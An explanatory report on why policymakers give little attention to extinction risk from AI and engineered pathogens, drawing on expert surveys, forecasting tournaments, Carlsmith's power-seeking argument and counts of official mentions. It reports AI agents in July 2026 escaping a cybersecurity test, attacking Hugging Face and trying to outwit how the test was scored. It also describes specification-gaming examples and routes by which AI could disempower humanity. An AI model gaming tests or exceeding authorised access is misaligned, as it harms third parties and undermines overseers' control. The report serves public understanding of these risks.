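# Why policy debate says little about extinction risk from emerging technologies

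## What the claim says and where it came from

Many researchers think politicians and officials pay far too little attention to the chance that new technologies, chiefly artificial intelligence (AI) and engineered pathogens, could wipe out humanity. Two studies, one of AI scientists and one of people involved in policy, illustrate the contrast behind this complaint. In 2012, Müller and Bostrom asked the 100 most-cited AI scientists what machines able to do most human jobs would mean for humanity, and 29 answered. *Managing Existential Risk from Emerging Technologies* (Beckstead and Ord, 2014) reports that the median respondent gave an 8% chance to the worst option on offer, "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". For *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk* (2021), Nathan and Hyams interviewed 16 people involved in AI or biotechnology policy in 2019 and 2020, including civil servants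 in national governments and international bodies. One interviewee, who had written AI policy, was not sure what the response to a big international AI crisis would be. A United Nations policy lead on health security said of pandemics that "if a crisis hits tomorrow, it's too late".

The evidence on both sides is thin. Fewer than a third of the scientists replied, and Nathan and Hyams found their interviewees through trusted contacts and referrals. Both studies also predate the AI systems of the mid-2020s.

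### Existential, extinction and catastrophic risk

The usual definition of an existential risk goes back to *Existential Risks*, a 2002 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, one of the survey's two authors. Bostrom sorted dangers by how many people they reach (personal, local or global) and whether those people can recover (endurable or terminal). A stolen car is personal and endurable, a genocide is local and terminal, and the thinning of the ozone layer is global but endurable. An existential risk is both global and terminal, one where the bad outcome would "either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The second half of the definition covers futures in which people survive, for instance in a ruined civilisation that never recovers.

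Extinction risk is the risk that every human dies. Global catastrophic risk is broader, since it covers severe harm to a large part of humanity whether or not anyone survives. A government that plans for a pandemic killing a tenth of its population is dealing with a global catastrophic risk but may never have considered extinction. How much neglect an observer finds therefore depends partly on which term they use.

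Some writers dispute that extinction deserves its own category. *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, objects that Bostrom set the threshold needlessly high and so treated historical violence on a planetary scale as a lesser class of problem. Parson (2007), in *The Big One*, a review of an early book on catastrophe, put the important threshold at the destruction of advanced civilisation and thought the fate of "the remaining hungry bands" mattered less.

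Emerging technologies, here mainly AI and biotechnology, are those whose capabilities and effects are still changing fast. The policy agenda is the limited set of problems that officials are seriously working on at a given time. Salience is the weight people give an issue when they vote or set priorities. It is separate from what they believe about the issue, so a voter can think AI might end humanity and still choose a candidate based on housing prices.

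### What counts as attention

A risk can receive attention in at least four ways: public figures mention it, officials put it on their agenda, governments spend money on it, or the law regulates it. A risk receives some of these kinds of attention without the others more often than the word "attention" suggests.

Beckstead and Ord's own chapter is an example of a mention, since it discussed human extinction at some length in the 2014 annual report of the UK Government Chief Scientific Adviser. The report states that its contributions do not represent any government's policy. Richard Posner, a US appeals court judge who wrote the book that Parson reviewed, had a similar gap in mind ten years earlier. RFF's *Environmental Catastrophe and Cost-Benefit Analysis*, an account of a talk he gave at the research institute Resources for the Future, describes his aim as moving talk of global disaster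 out of cinema lobbies and into Congress.

Getting an issue onto the agenda is harder, partly because few procedures require officials to explain what they leave off it. In the United States, the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA) in the White House reviews proposed federal rules to check whether their benefits exceed their costs. *Catastrophic Risk Review* (2022) points out that OIRA does not examine how agencies choose which problems to work on. An agency therefore has to defend a clumsy rule on dangerous pathogens to OIRA, but not the lack of one. The paper proposes that OIRA lead a separate review of catastrophic risks and of what government could do about them.

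Money is easier to count, though the figures can mislead. Posner's chapter *Why so little is being done about the catastrophic risks* reports that US federal spending on defence against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear terrorism rose from $368 million in 2002, plus a supplement of $203 million, to more than $2 billion in 2003. The total does not show how much of this spending addressed the risk of an attack that could kill most of humanity. Posner also found that nobody had estimated what share of the government's research and development budget, then about $120 billion a year, went to protection against catastrophic risks.

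For some dangers, a budget is the wrong measure of what a government is doing. Parson observes that reducing the risk of bioterrorism depends less on spending than on police powers, laboratory security and control over who may do certain research. A government could regulate all of this strictly at little public cost, or spend heavily and regulate none of it.

Climate change shows that a topic can score high on all four counts while its worst outcomes go unexamined. When Parson wrote, two climate treaties were in force and dozens of jurisdictions had targets or policies. Yet official assessments focused on well-supported average projections and did not seriously consider even the top quarter of the standard range of warming, let alone anything that might end civilisation. Parson thought that real policy stakes had made it professionally risky to discuss the extremes. AI may be going the same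 way. It became a major issue in the 2026 US elections, but that alone doesn't show how much anyone said about extinction.

### Too little compared with what

Calling a risk underdiscussed relative to its size means comparing the risk with the attention it gets. Posner tried to quantify both with a method he called inverse cost-benefit analysis, which divides annual spending on a risk by the loss if the disaster happened. The result is the annual probability at which current spending would equal the expected loss. If the true probability is much higher, the government is spending too little.

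For bioterrorism, he imagined an attack that killed 100 million Americans and valued the losses, including collateral harms, at $1 quadrillion. US spending of about $2 billion a year then implied an annual probability of two in a million. Parson's own guess at the true figure was between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100, which is 50 to 5,000 times higher.

The comparison depends on its inputs, and the estimate of the risk is clearly the weakest of them. Parson admitted that no well-founded probability for such an attack existed. Another of Posner's cases was a hypothetical accident in which a particle accelerator sets off a chain reaction that consumes the Earth. Assessors at the Brookhaven laboratory in the United States produced upper bounds for it from 1 in 50,000 per year to 1 in 500 billion, depending on their assumptions. With a range that wide, an analyst can conclude almost anything about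 whether the risk is neglected. Experts' estimates for AI and engineered pandemics have the same problem.

Analysts can also undercount the attention a risk receives, and Parson found two cases of this in Posner's work. Posner counted about $2 billion of US spending on climate science but left out about $3 billion on climate technology. He also put spending on the accelerator risk at zero, although laboratories had paid for formal risk assessments.

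Finally, the claim would fail if policy could do nothing useful. Parson's criticism of the method makes this precise. Suppose that spending E lowers the probability of disaster P according to P = k·E^(−a), where k is a constant and a measures how well the spending works. If the disaster would cause a loss L, society wants to minimise spending plus expected loss, E + P·L, which is lowest when E/L = a·P. Posner's rule compares E/L with P alone, which is right only when a equals 1. If a is close to zero, the best budget is close to zero too, however terrible the disaster. A small budget would also be best if a small sum could remove the risk entirely, because further spending would achieve nothing.

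Beckstead and Ord partly answer this last objection. They argue that governments should investigate possible threats and responses even while both remain speculative, because nobody can learn to manage extinction by trial and error. This is a reasonable case for research and discussion, but it gives much less support to any particular regulation. It also still requires some minimum of scientific plausibility, as they say.

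### From Bostrom to *The Precipice*

The complaint was first made about scholars. Bostrom wrote in 2002 that they had produced more work on the dung fly than on existential risks. He suggested this was because the gravest dangers came from future technologies that people had only begun to understand, the subject was speculative and crossed many disciplines, and thinking about it was depressing. He also gave reasons why such risks are hard to manage, and these apply to governments too. No society has lived through an existential disaster, so people's fear is a poor guide to how large the threat is. Preventing one is also a global public good, meaning that it benefits every country, including those that don't help pay for it, and markets tend to supply too little of such goods. Bostrom wanted more public awareness so that political debate about countermeasures could start.

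Parts of his list of technologies now look dated. He ranked the ways humanity might suddenly die out roughly by likelihood, with little confidence in the order. The deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, in the form of tiny self-replicating machines, came first. Nuclear war was second, the shutdown of a computer simulation we might be living in was third, badly programmed superintelligence was fourth, and a genetically engineered virus was fifth.

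In *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004), Posner directed the complaint at government, writing that catastrophic risks received less attention than the federal deficit, drug addiction or same-sex marriage. He groups the reasons into cultural, psychological and economic factors, according to the table of contents reproduced by the bookseller Powell's. Nathan and Hyams list the decentralised international political system among the economic factors. According to the publisher's description at Labyrinth Books, neither scientists nor politicians ignorant of science should have sole charge of averting catastrophe.

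Posner's argument, however, gives little support to the claim about AI, because in 2004 he did not yet consider AI a serious danger that governments could neglect. He set aside superintelligent machines and self-replicating nanomachines because they would need decades of scientific advances to become real threats. The four risks he kept were asteroids, the accelerator accident, climate change and bioterrorism.

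Four years later, Posner (2008) applied the same complaint to two recent disasters in *Public policy towards catastrophe*, which compared the Indian Ocean tsunami of 2004 with the flooding of New Orleans in 2005. The US Army Corps of Engineers had put the yearly probability of the New Orleans flood at 0.33%, which adds up to almost 10% over thirty years. If officials can underprepare for a familiar hazard with published odds, then novelty and uncertainty cannot fully explain neglect. According to *Thinking about the indeterminate*, a review of Posner's book in Issues in Science and Technology, people make decisions one at a time and fail to see how small risks add up, a habit that would produce this kind of neglect.

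Bostrom returned to the subject in 2013 with *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, an article in *Global Policy*. As the title suggests, he now addressed people who set priorities, and he stressed that most of the people who would benefit from prevention belong to future generations.

Beckstead and Ord, both then at Oxford, brought the argument into an official publication the following year. They first explained why they worried about technology rather than nature. Humans have existed for some 200,000 years, or 2,000 centuries. If natural disasters had carried a 1 in 500 chance of extinction per century, the odds of surviving that long would have been (1 − 1/500)^2,000, or less than 2%, so the natural risk is probably lower than 1 in 500. Bostrom had already noted that a long record of survival may prove less than it seems to, because no one is around to observe a planet whose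 inhabitants died out. Inventions have no comparable record. Nuclear weapons had existed for only about seventy years, and President Kennedy later put the chance of war during the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and even.

Their chapter covered engineered pathogens, AI and geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the Earth's climate. The evidence on pathogens was more concrete than the evidence on AI. In 2001 Australian researchers modified mousepox, normally a mild disease in mice, and accidentally made it kill 60% of them, including animals immune to the original virus. Beckstead and Ord warned readers not to take the 2012 survey at face value, because AI scientists are experts in building systems, not in forecasting their social effects. They also reported that a 2009 panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence had been sceptical of any large-scale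 loss of control. They criticised the panel for giving no reasons, but concluded from the disagreement only that nobody could rule the risk out, so governments should include it when they scan for future threats.

They give the most compact account of the politics in this early literature. Even a large country acting in its citizens' interests has reason to underinvest in a global public good, and a single country that refuses to comply may undo the efforts of the rest. Agreement is hard to reach because preparations are speculative. Regulators and a few industries bear the costs of regulation, while the benefits are mostly invisible and spread thinly among people, many of whom are not yet born.

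Ord developed the case for general readers in *The Precipice* (2020). By then, AI that escapes human control had become the top concern, followed by engineered pandemics, and nanotechnology no longer received much attention. Ord attributed the neglect of these risks to the public-goods problem, politicians' focus on the next election, the newness of the danger, and habits of thought that make an unprecedented disaster hard to take seriously.

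Industry money has only a small place in these works. The nearest thing to it is Beckstead and Ord's remark about concentrated costs, since a company facing such costs has a motive to fight the regulation. With that addition, the candidate causes are:

- weak incentives, because those who pay for prevention receive only a small part of the benefit
- distorted judgement of dangers that are improbable, unprecedented or too large to picture
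- poor transmission of what experts know to the officials who could act on it
- competition for space on the policy agenda from problems that are nearer or easier to see
- industry money spent to shape or block regulation

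## How large experts think the risk is, and how far the estimates can be trusted

Those five causes are worth explaining only if the risk is large enough for neglect to matter. The available estimates come from surveys of AI researchers, forecasting exercises, and remarks by current and former AI company staff, and they range from a small fraction of 1% to near certainty. They differ partly because people disagree and partly because people are often answering different questions.

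### What AI researchers answer

The longest series comes from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace that has surveyed authors at leading AI venues since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reported the answers of 2,778 researchers from October 2023. The survey's main extinction question, reproduced in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Among the 1,321 people who received and answered it, the median was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. The mean is higher because a minority gave very large figures.

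The current figures come from AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, published in September 2026 from answers given in December 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report, gives the details. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses belonging to people who had published at six leading venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and 1,580 remained after the organisers removed those they had invited by mistake. The median answer to the main question was now 10% and the mean 18.3%. Across three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance and 26% gave at least 25%.

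The median's rise from 5% to 10% overstates how much opinion changed. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so a modest shift in opinion can move the median from one round number to the next. The mean rose by only about two points. The spread of answers is more informative. Hanania notes in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that a quarter of the researchers in the newer survey answered 1% or less and another quarter 25% or more, and concludes that the field can't agree on anything.

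The researchers' 10% estimate covers permanent disempowerment, in which people survive, as well as extinction. The main version of the question sets no deadline, and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that such a probability is not very informative without a time span.

More of the same researchers were concerned about other risks. According to Portfolio, 83% saw substantial or extreme cause for concern in AI making it easier to spread false information. Around 70% had that level of concern about dangerous groups using AI to get powerful tools such as engineered viruses, compared with 46% for powerful AI with badly set goals. In a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern when asked an open question. This is consistent with the 10% median, since a person can take a risk seriously without ranking it first.

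### Warnings from inside the companies

In September 2026 the public debate focused more on individuals than on surveys. Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic, saying that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who works at Anthropic on making AI systems follow human values, then put the chance of human extinction from AI at more than 10% within the next decade, as reported in the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). The newspaper's own summary kept the percentage but changed the period to "this decade", and Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, a critique of such figures, gave the deadline as 2030, about six years earlier than Hubinger's.

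Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who helped to develop modern AI, told the BBC that a 10% risk of extinction within a decade did not seem unreasonable. He also said "Nobody knows how to estimate it", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. Other insiders give higher estimates, including Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, who puts the odds of extinction at about even. His estimate is cited in SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech report on a series of video interviews. Palisade Research, the non-profit behind the interviews, admits that it recruited through its own contacts and that members of safety teams are overrepresented.

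Many warnings concern something milder than extinction. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reports that more than 270 experts consulted by the MIT AI Risk Initiative gave a 10% chance of catastrophic harm from AI within five years if nobody adds safeguards. Catastrophic harm meant more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, so a bad enough cyberattack could qualify without killing anyone. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that the AI researcher Paul Christiano warned of "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term, which is closer to extinction but not the same thing.

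The best-known collective warning is a single sentence that the Center for AI Safety, a research group in San Francisco, published in May 2023. It called reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". Its signatories included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Daniela Amodei of Anthropic and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The statement is good evidence that leading people in the field took the possibility seriously, but it gives no probability and doesn't show how likely they thought extinction was. Someone who put the risk at 0.5% and someone who put it at 50% could both have signed.

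### Experts against superforecasters

Beckstead and Ord warned that AI researchers are not expert forecasters. Superforecasters are "skilled generalist forecasters" (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026) who have predicted political, economic and other events unusually well in past contests, usually without special knowledge of the subject.

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies prediction, asked 89 superforecasters and 80 experts to estimate the risks of catastrophe and extinction. The participants first gave their own estimates, then argued in teams and revised them. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2023) reports the results. It defines "catastrophe" as the death of at least 10% of humanity within a five-year period, and "extinction" as a fall in the population to below 5,000.

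| Median probability by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| Extinction caused by engineered pathogens | 1% | 0.01% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2.1% |
| Catastrophe caused by engineered pathogens | 3% | 0.8% |

The two groups' estimates differed by a factor of about eight for extinction from AI and a hundred for extinction from engineered pathogens, but by less than four for a pathogen catastrophe. Dividing the medians roughly suggests that the experts thought one such catastrophe in three would cause human extinction, while the superforecasters thought one in eighty would. So in biology the main dispute is whether a terrible epidemic could reach the last survivors. Eric Xing, a machine-learning professor who also has a doctorate in microbiology, gives the sceptical side some support in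 Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*. He compares building such a virus to assembling Lego without instructions, where one misplaced piece ruins the whole.

The two groups argued for months, with prizes for persuasive reasoning, but barely narrowed the gap between their estimates. In *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025), the institute checked their short-range predictions. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, and people who did well on the near-term questions were not systematically more or less worried about the long term. The superforecasters' general record is a reason to take their lower estimates seriously, but they did not show better judgement about AI in particular.

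*Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025), a later study by the institute, asked 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 superforecasters about epidemics that people cause, by accident or on purpose, and that kill more than 100,000. The median expert put the chance at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% a year if AI language models could match a team of top virologists at solving laboratory problems. This question is much easier to reason about than extinction, because epidemics and laboratory accidents have happened before. But an epidemic that kills 100,000 people is far smaller than one that kills everybody.

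### What a 1% risk amounts to

Multiplying the probability of extinction by the number of people who would die gives the expected deaths, which are easier to compare with familiar dangers. If the chance of extinction by 2100 is 1% and the world population is 8.2 billion, the expected toll is 82 million, not counting people who haven't been born yet. Spread over the 74 years from 2026, that is about 1.1 million deaths a year. With a 0.1% chance, it is about 110,000 a year.

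The World Health Organization's *Global status report on road safety 2023* counts about 1.19 million road deaths in 2021. By this calculation, a 1% risk of extinction amounts to nearly as many expected deaths a year as road traffic causes, and a 0.1% risk to about a tenth as many. The experts' median estimate for AI alone in the tournament would give 3.3 million expected deaths a year, and the superforecasters' would give 420,000.

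The even spread assumes that the danger is the same every year and that all 8.2 billion people stay alive to face it. The second assumption inflates the total, because if extinction came in 2090, most people alive today would already have died of something else. People alive today have roughly 45 years left on average, so counting only those who would still be alive at extinction would give perhaps 60% of the figures above. If the danger falls mostly within the next decade, as Hubinger thinks, nearly everyone now alive would be counted, and the yearly toll over that decade would be much higher.

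Governments also find it harder to tell whether a policy reduces expected deaths from extinction than whether it reduces road deaths. Road deaths happen every year, so officials can see whether a new speed limit reduces them. The most likely number of deaths from extinction in any year is zero, and nobody can observe whether a policy has lowered the probability from 1% to 0.5%.

### Where the percentages come from

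All of this depends on the initial percentage, and the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue against relying on it in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). Forecasters can get a probability from past cases, as a car insurer does from crash records, or derive it from a well-tested theory, as astronomers can for an asteroid on a known path. Human extinction has no set of similar past events to count, and there is no accepted theory of how advanced AI will behave. That leaves personal judgement, which policymakers cannot check. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, told Scripps News that such estimates are unscientific because they cannot be disproved.

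Forecasters reply that they can at least be tested on shorter-term questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's current panel asks experts, experienced forecasters and the public for measurable predictions about AI and scores them over time, according to Insider.gr's Greek version of a Bloomberg article. This is worth doing, though the results of the 2022 tournament suggest that it may not settle the long-range dispute. Waiting will not settle it either. Suppose one forecaster puts extinction by 2100 at 0.1% and another at 5%. If humanity survives, the evidence favours the first by a ratio of only 0.999 to 0.95, or about 1.05 to 1.

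*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) adds that experts have no track record on human-level AI itself. Past forecasters tended to place it 15 to 25 years away no matter when they were asked, although the data on this are limited.

Self-selection is a more ordinary problem. A reader of Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), a summary of the 2023 results, objected that researchers who don't worry about AI may never have opened a survey that only 15% completed. The newer survey had an even lower response rate. Even if every researcher who gave no answer puts the risk below 10%, roughly 760 of the 19,874 invited, or about 4%, put it at 10% or more. That is a much weaker finding than "half of AI researchers".

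The bias could also run the other way. Portfolio reports that staff of the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the venues AI Impacts drew from. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes that surveys may attract people who are optimistic about the field's potential. The Harvard event in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* shows how much selection can matter. The audience had chosen to attend a discussion of the subject, and their median estimate before it started was about 50%. They were asked a slightly different question from the researchers, more than two years later, but neither difference seems likely to explain a tenfold gap.

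Agreement among respondents isn't a sign of accuracy either. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 language models from 33 developers answered the AI Impacts question. The median was 10%, and nine tenths of the answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, a far narrower range than among human experts. Language models learn from text that includes the surveys and the arguments about them, so they are probably repeating a number from that text.

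The third difficulty is that estimates depend on how the question is worded. In 2023 AI Impacts asked some researchers how likely AI advances of any kind were to cause human extinction or disempowerment, and asked others how likely the same outcome was through people's inability to control AI. The median was 5% for the first question and 10% for the second, even though the second outcome cannot be more likely, because it is only one of the ways the first could happen. No one contradicted themselves, since each group answered only one version, but the result shows how much a vivid scenario can raise estimates.

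The AI Impacts *FAQ* on the survey's methods reports that several wordings produced similar answers. That fairly describes the 2023 results as a whole, in which between 38% and 51% of researchers, depending on the question's wording, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction.

Larger changes in question format have larger effects. When the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed members of the public, their median estimate of the risk of extinction from AI was several orders of magnitude lower if the question asked for odds and listed other very unlikely events for comparison. Nobody knows how much experts' estimates would change, but people evidently find it hard to tell small probabilities apart when they answer in percentages. The surveys support the claim that many AI researchers don't dismiss the risk, but they don't justify treating 10% as a measurement of it.

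### Whether the argument behind the numbers holds

If the percentages cannot be trusted on their own, their credibility depends on the reasons behind them. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk et al., 2025) describes two routes to extinction. The first is through accidents and misuse, such as AI helping someone make a new pathogen. In the second, an AI system pursues goals that conflict with human survival and people cannot stop it.

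The philosopher Joe Carlsmith turned the second route into a calculation in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He broke the argument into six steps, all by 2070, and gave each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones hold:

- it becomes possible and affordable to build powerful AI systems that plan and act (65%)
- people have strong incentives to build them (80%)
- it is much harder to build systems with the right goals than systems that only look good enough to use (40%)
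- some of the faulty systems seek power over people in high-impact ways (65%)
- this grows until humanity has lost all power (40%)
- that loss is an existential catastrophe (95%)

Multiplied together, they give about 5%. Carlsmith later raised his overall figure to above 10%.

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher Thorstad (2026) challenges the third and fourth steps. Both rely on instrumental convergence, the idea that power is useful for almost any goal and that many different AI systems will therefore seek it. Thorstad says this conflates claims of very different strength. Power may help a system reach its goals, but that doesn't mean the system will pursue it, because agents have several goals at once. Money would help with most of Thorstad's own goals, but he would not rob a bank for it, since he also cares about other people and the law. The argument requires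 a still stronger claim, that many AI systems would seek power to a degree that permanently disempowers humanity.

Thorstad accepts that AI systems often learn the wrong goal. One system, rewarded for reducing the number of dry tomato plants it could see, put a bucket over its head. Another, trained to open chests with keys, learned to collect keys instead. But these were simple systems, and Thorstad thinks modern language models understand instructions too well to fail so crudely. He asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, whether it would infect every living person with tumours to speed up cancer research, and it refused for sensible moral reasons. He also finds that mathematical theorems about power-seeking, which are meant to prove that most goals favour keeping one's options open, do not establish the strong claim.

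Thorstad has found a gap in the argument, although his evidence about current models is weaker than his logic. A chatbot's answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of what a system will do when it is working towards a goal. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of a cybersecurity test and attacked the company Hugging Face. SMARTmania reports that outside investigators found about 700 agents took part, mainly to learn how the test was scored and to outwit it. Those systems understood language well and still pursued a narrow goal far beyond what anyone had authorised. However, they were not trying to gain power over humanity, and Thorstad says nobody has shown that the first kind of behaviour would lead to the second.

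His criticism lowers the estimate, but not to zero. If the fourth step had a probability of 6.5% instead of 65%, Carlsmith's product would fall from about 5% to about 0.5%, close to the superforecasters' median. The criticism also does not apply to the first route, since a person who uses AI to design a virus already has the motive.

In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, published in the magazine *Noema*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and two other AI researchers doubt the later steps. They point out that AI depends on people for electricity, chips, mines and repairs. A system that killed everyone would destroy its own support unless machines already ran the whole economy, and robotics is developing much more slowly than software. People could intervene at each move towards full automation or towards letting AI control weapons of mass destruction. The researchers conclude that extinction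 by rogue AI is possible but very unlikely.

Dependence on people is a good reason to doubt a sudden extinction in the next few years. It is less reassuring over a century, because companies have commercial reasons to automate the work that makes people necessary. Checkpoints also help only if somebody is watching for them and ready to act, which is a reason for some official attention.

### What a low or uncertain probability can justify

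The legal scholars Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that governments should act despite this doubt. They say most experts who warn about extinction claim only that nobody can rule it out, not that it is likely. They rely on the precautionary principle, which holds that a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to delay prevention when the harm could be serious and irreversible. They also argue that international law already obliges states to regulate AI for this reason.

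Richards and colleagues compare such reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a slight chance of hell makes it rational to believe in God. If a disaster counts as infinitely bad, any probability above zero outweighs every other problem, and governments would have to drop everything else. This objection works against infinite stakes but not against the road-death comparison, which uses a finite number of people and a probability of 1% or 0.1%. An opponent of that comparison has to argue that the true probability is far lower, but without a reference class, a confident low estimate is as hard to defend as a confident high one.

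Readers commenting on Hanania's article add that a 2% risk and a 17% risk call for much the same response, so the exact figure may matter less than it seems to. They also say that some low forecasts may already assume that governments will step in. If so, citing those forecasts as a reason not to regulate would be circular.

None of this helps unless some policy lowers the risk at a tolerable cost, as Parson's formula implied. Narayanan and Kapoor are sceptical of the numbers, but they recommend measures that would be useful even if the risk turned out to be negligible. Better monitoring of AI incidents would probably qualify, but a long halt to AI research would not, because its cost is justified only if the danger is real.

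The experts in the institute's 2025 study estimated that the yearly risk of a large human-caused epidemic would drop from 1.5% to 0.4% if governments required companies to screen orders for synthetic DNA and if AI developers protected their models against misuse. These figures are forecasts too, but the measures are specific and fairly cheap, and they would also guard against much smaller attacks.

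The experts agree on fewer points about AI itself. In the December 2024 survey, 72% of researchers wanted more work on AI safety. When AI Impacts asked which speed of development would make them most optimistic, 34% chose faster development, 29% the current speed and 34% slower development.

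## How often extinction risk appears in official documents, legislatures and budgets

Even a doubtful risk can justify some official research and discussion. Documents, debates and budgets give a rough idea of how much of this already happens outside elections. Very few researchers have counted mentions of human extinction itself. Most have counted mentions of AI, or of catastrophe in general, so their figures are only indirect evidence of how much attention extinction receives.

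### United Nations documents

For the most direct count, in *Existential Risks to Humanity Should Concern International Policymakers*, Boyd and Wilson (2020) searched the UN Digital Library, a very large collection of UN documents. They found 97 mentions of existential risks, of which 67 (69%) were about nuclear war. They describe mentions of other existential risks, or of existential risks as a category, as scant. They wanted member states to take up AI, synthetic biology (the engineering of living things), geoengineering and supervolcanoes in the way the UN already dealt with nuclear war and asteroids.

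Nuclear war is mentioned most often partly because it is an older subject. The UN General Assembly's first resolution, in 1946, concerned atomic energy, and committees and treaties have produced documents on the subject for decades. A count of mentions also gives a passing remark the same weight as a whole report.

Boyd and Wilson's search predates a change in the UN's language. In September 2021 the Secretary-General published the report *Our Common Agenda*. finm and ab (2021) point out in *Major UN report discusses existential risk and future generations (summary)* that it discussed existential risk by name and addressed biological dangers. In 2023 UNDRR, the UN's disaster risk office, and ISC, an international council of scientific bodies, issued a note on hazards with catastrophic or existential potential and then commissioned a longer review. A new search would therefore find more, but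 a handful of reports is still a small share of what the UN publishes.

Governments tend to use milder words in joint statements than scientists do. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) compares a statement from each group. The declaration that the United States, China and 27 others signed at a UK summit in 2023 referred to "substantial risks" from misuse and from problems of control. A few months later, a group of leading scientists from the United States and China wrote of "catastrophic or even existential risks to humanity within our lifetimes", so a search for "existential" would find only their statement.

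### What legislators talk about

Legislators discuss AI more than they used to. *Policy and Governance*, from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, counts mentions of AI in the legislative proceedings of 75 countries. The total rose from 1,557 in 2023 to 1,889 in 2024, more than nine times the 2016 level. The 2024 total is still only about 25 mentions per country, and the count doesn't separate mentions of extinction risk from mentions of other AI topics.

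*Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026) looks more closely at what politicians mean by AI risk, but only where they discuss AI and work. Across 33 parliaments, lost jobs and income made up 53.1% of what members said about threats, followed by control over workers at 19.5% and the fear of falling behind in the AI economy at 14.8%. The study shows that "AI risk" in parliamentary records often means a risk to jobs or income, but it cannot show how often the same members raised extinction.

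Politicians can also raise a subject in opinion articles, where they have more freedom than in a debate with a fixed topic. Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024), in *Setting the AI Agenda*, searched leading Swedish newspapers from January 2000 to October 2023. They found 318 opinion pieces that mentioned AI and judged 74 to be really about it. Academics wrote 31 of these, people in industry 15, politicians 14 and campaign or charitable groups 10, and industry and academic authors co-wrote the other four. Three researchers recorded whether each article's central argument concerned a short-term risk, a long-term risk or no risk. Long-term risks included hypothetical scenarios and threats to humanity's existence.

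Eleven articles were about long-term risk, and none was by a politician. Of the politicians' 14 articles, nine had no central argument about risk and three were about short-term risk (the published table does not account for the other two). But few other Swedes wrote about long-term risk either. None of the computer scientists in the sample did, and one mathematician was responsible for four of the eleven articles. The sample also ends less than a year after the release of ChatGPT, and a politician who publishes nothing on a subject may still work on it in committee.

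The widest survey of the US Congress is an informal one published online in January 2026. It used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to search the web for every member's public statements on AI. A second model, GPT-4o, scored the members on how seriously they took artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI that can do most mental work as well as people can), how much they worried about a threat to humanity as a whole, and how much they focused on competition with China. The search found no substantial quotes about AI from 151 members, more than a quarter of Congress. About 20 members took AGI seriously.

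Not everyone in this small group was worried about extinction. Of the 21 members listed, seven were mainly or only concerned that the United States might lose a race with China. Interest in AGI did not follow party lines, but most of the members with the strongest concern about humanity's survival were Democrats.

These numbers are rough. Language models collected and scored the data, and the author checked many of the quotes but only a sample of the scores. When a search found nothing, the member may have said nothing, or the model may have missed a speech. The data also predate the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, so a new search would probably find fewer silent members.

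Counting hearings by title can miss discussion of extinction risk. In June 2025 a House committee held a hearing on competition with China titled "Algorithms and Authoritarians: Why U.S. AI Must Lead", which a count by title would classify as foreign policy. According to *Congress Asks Better Questions*, the committee's senior Democrat, Raja Krishnamoorthi, opened by playing a clip from *The Matrix* and warning of a rogue AI army. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* quotes another member, Jill Tokuda, who called artificial superintelligence one of the largest existential threats and asked what would happen if any country, including the United States, lost control of it.

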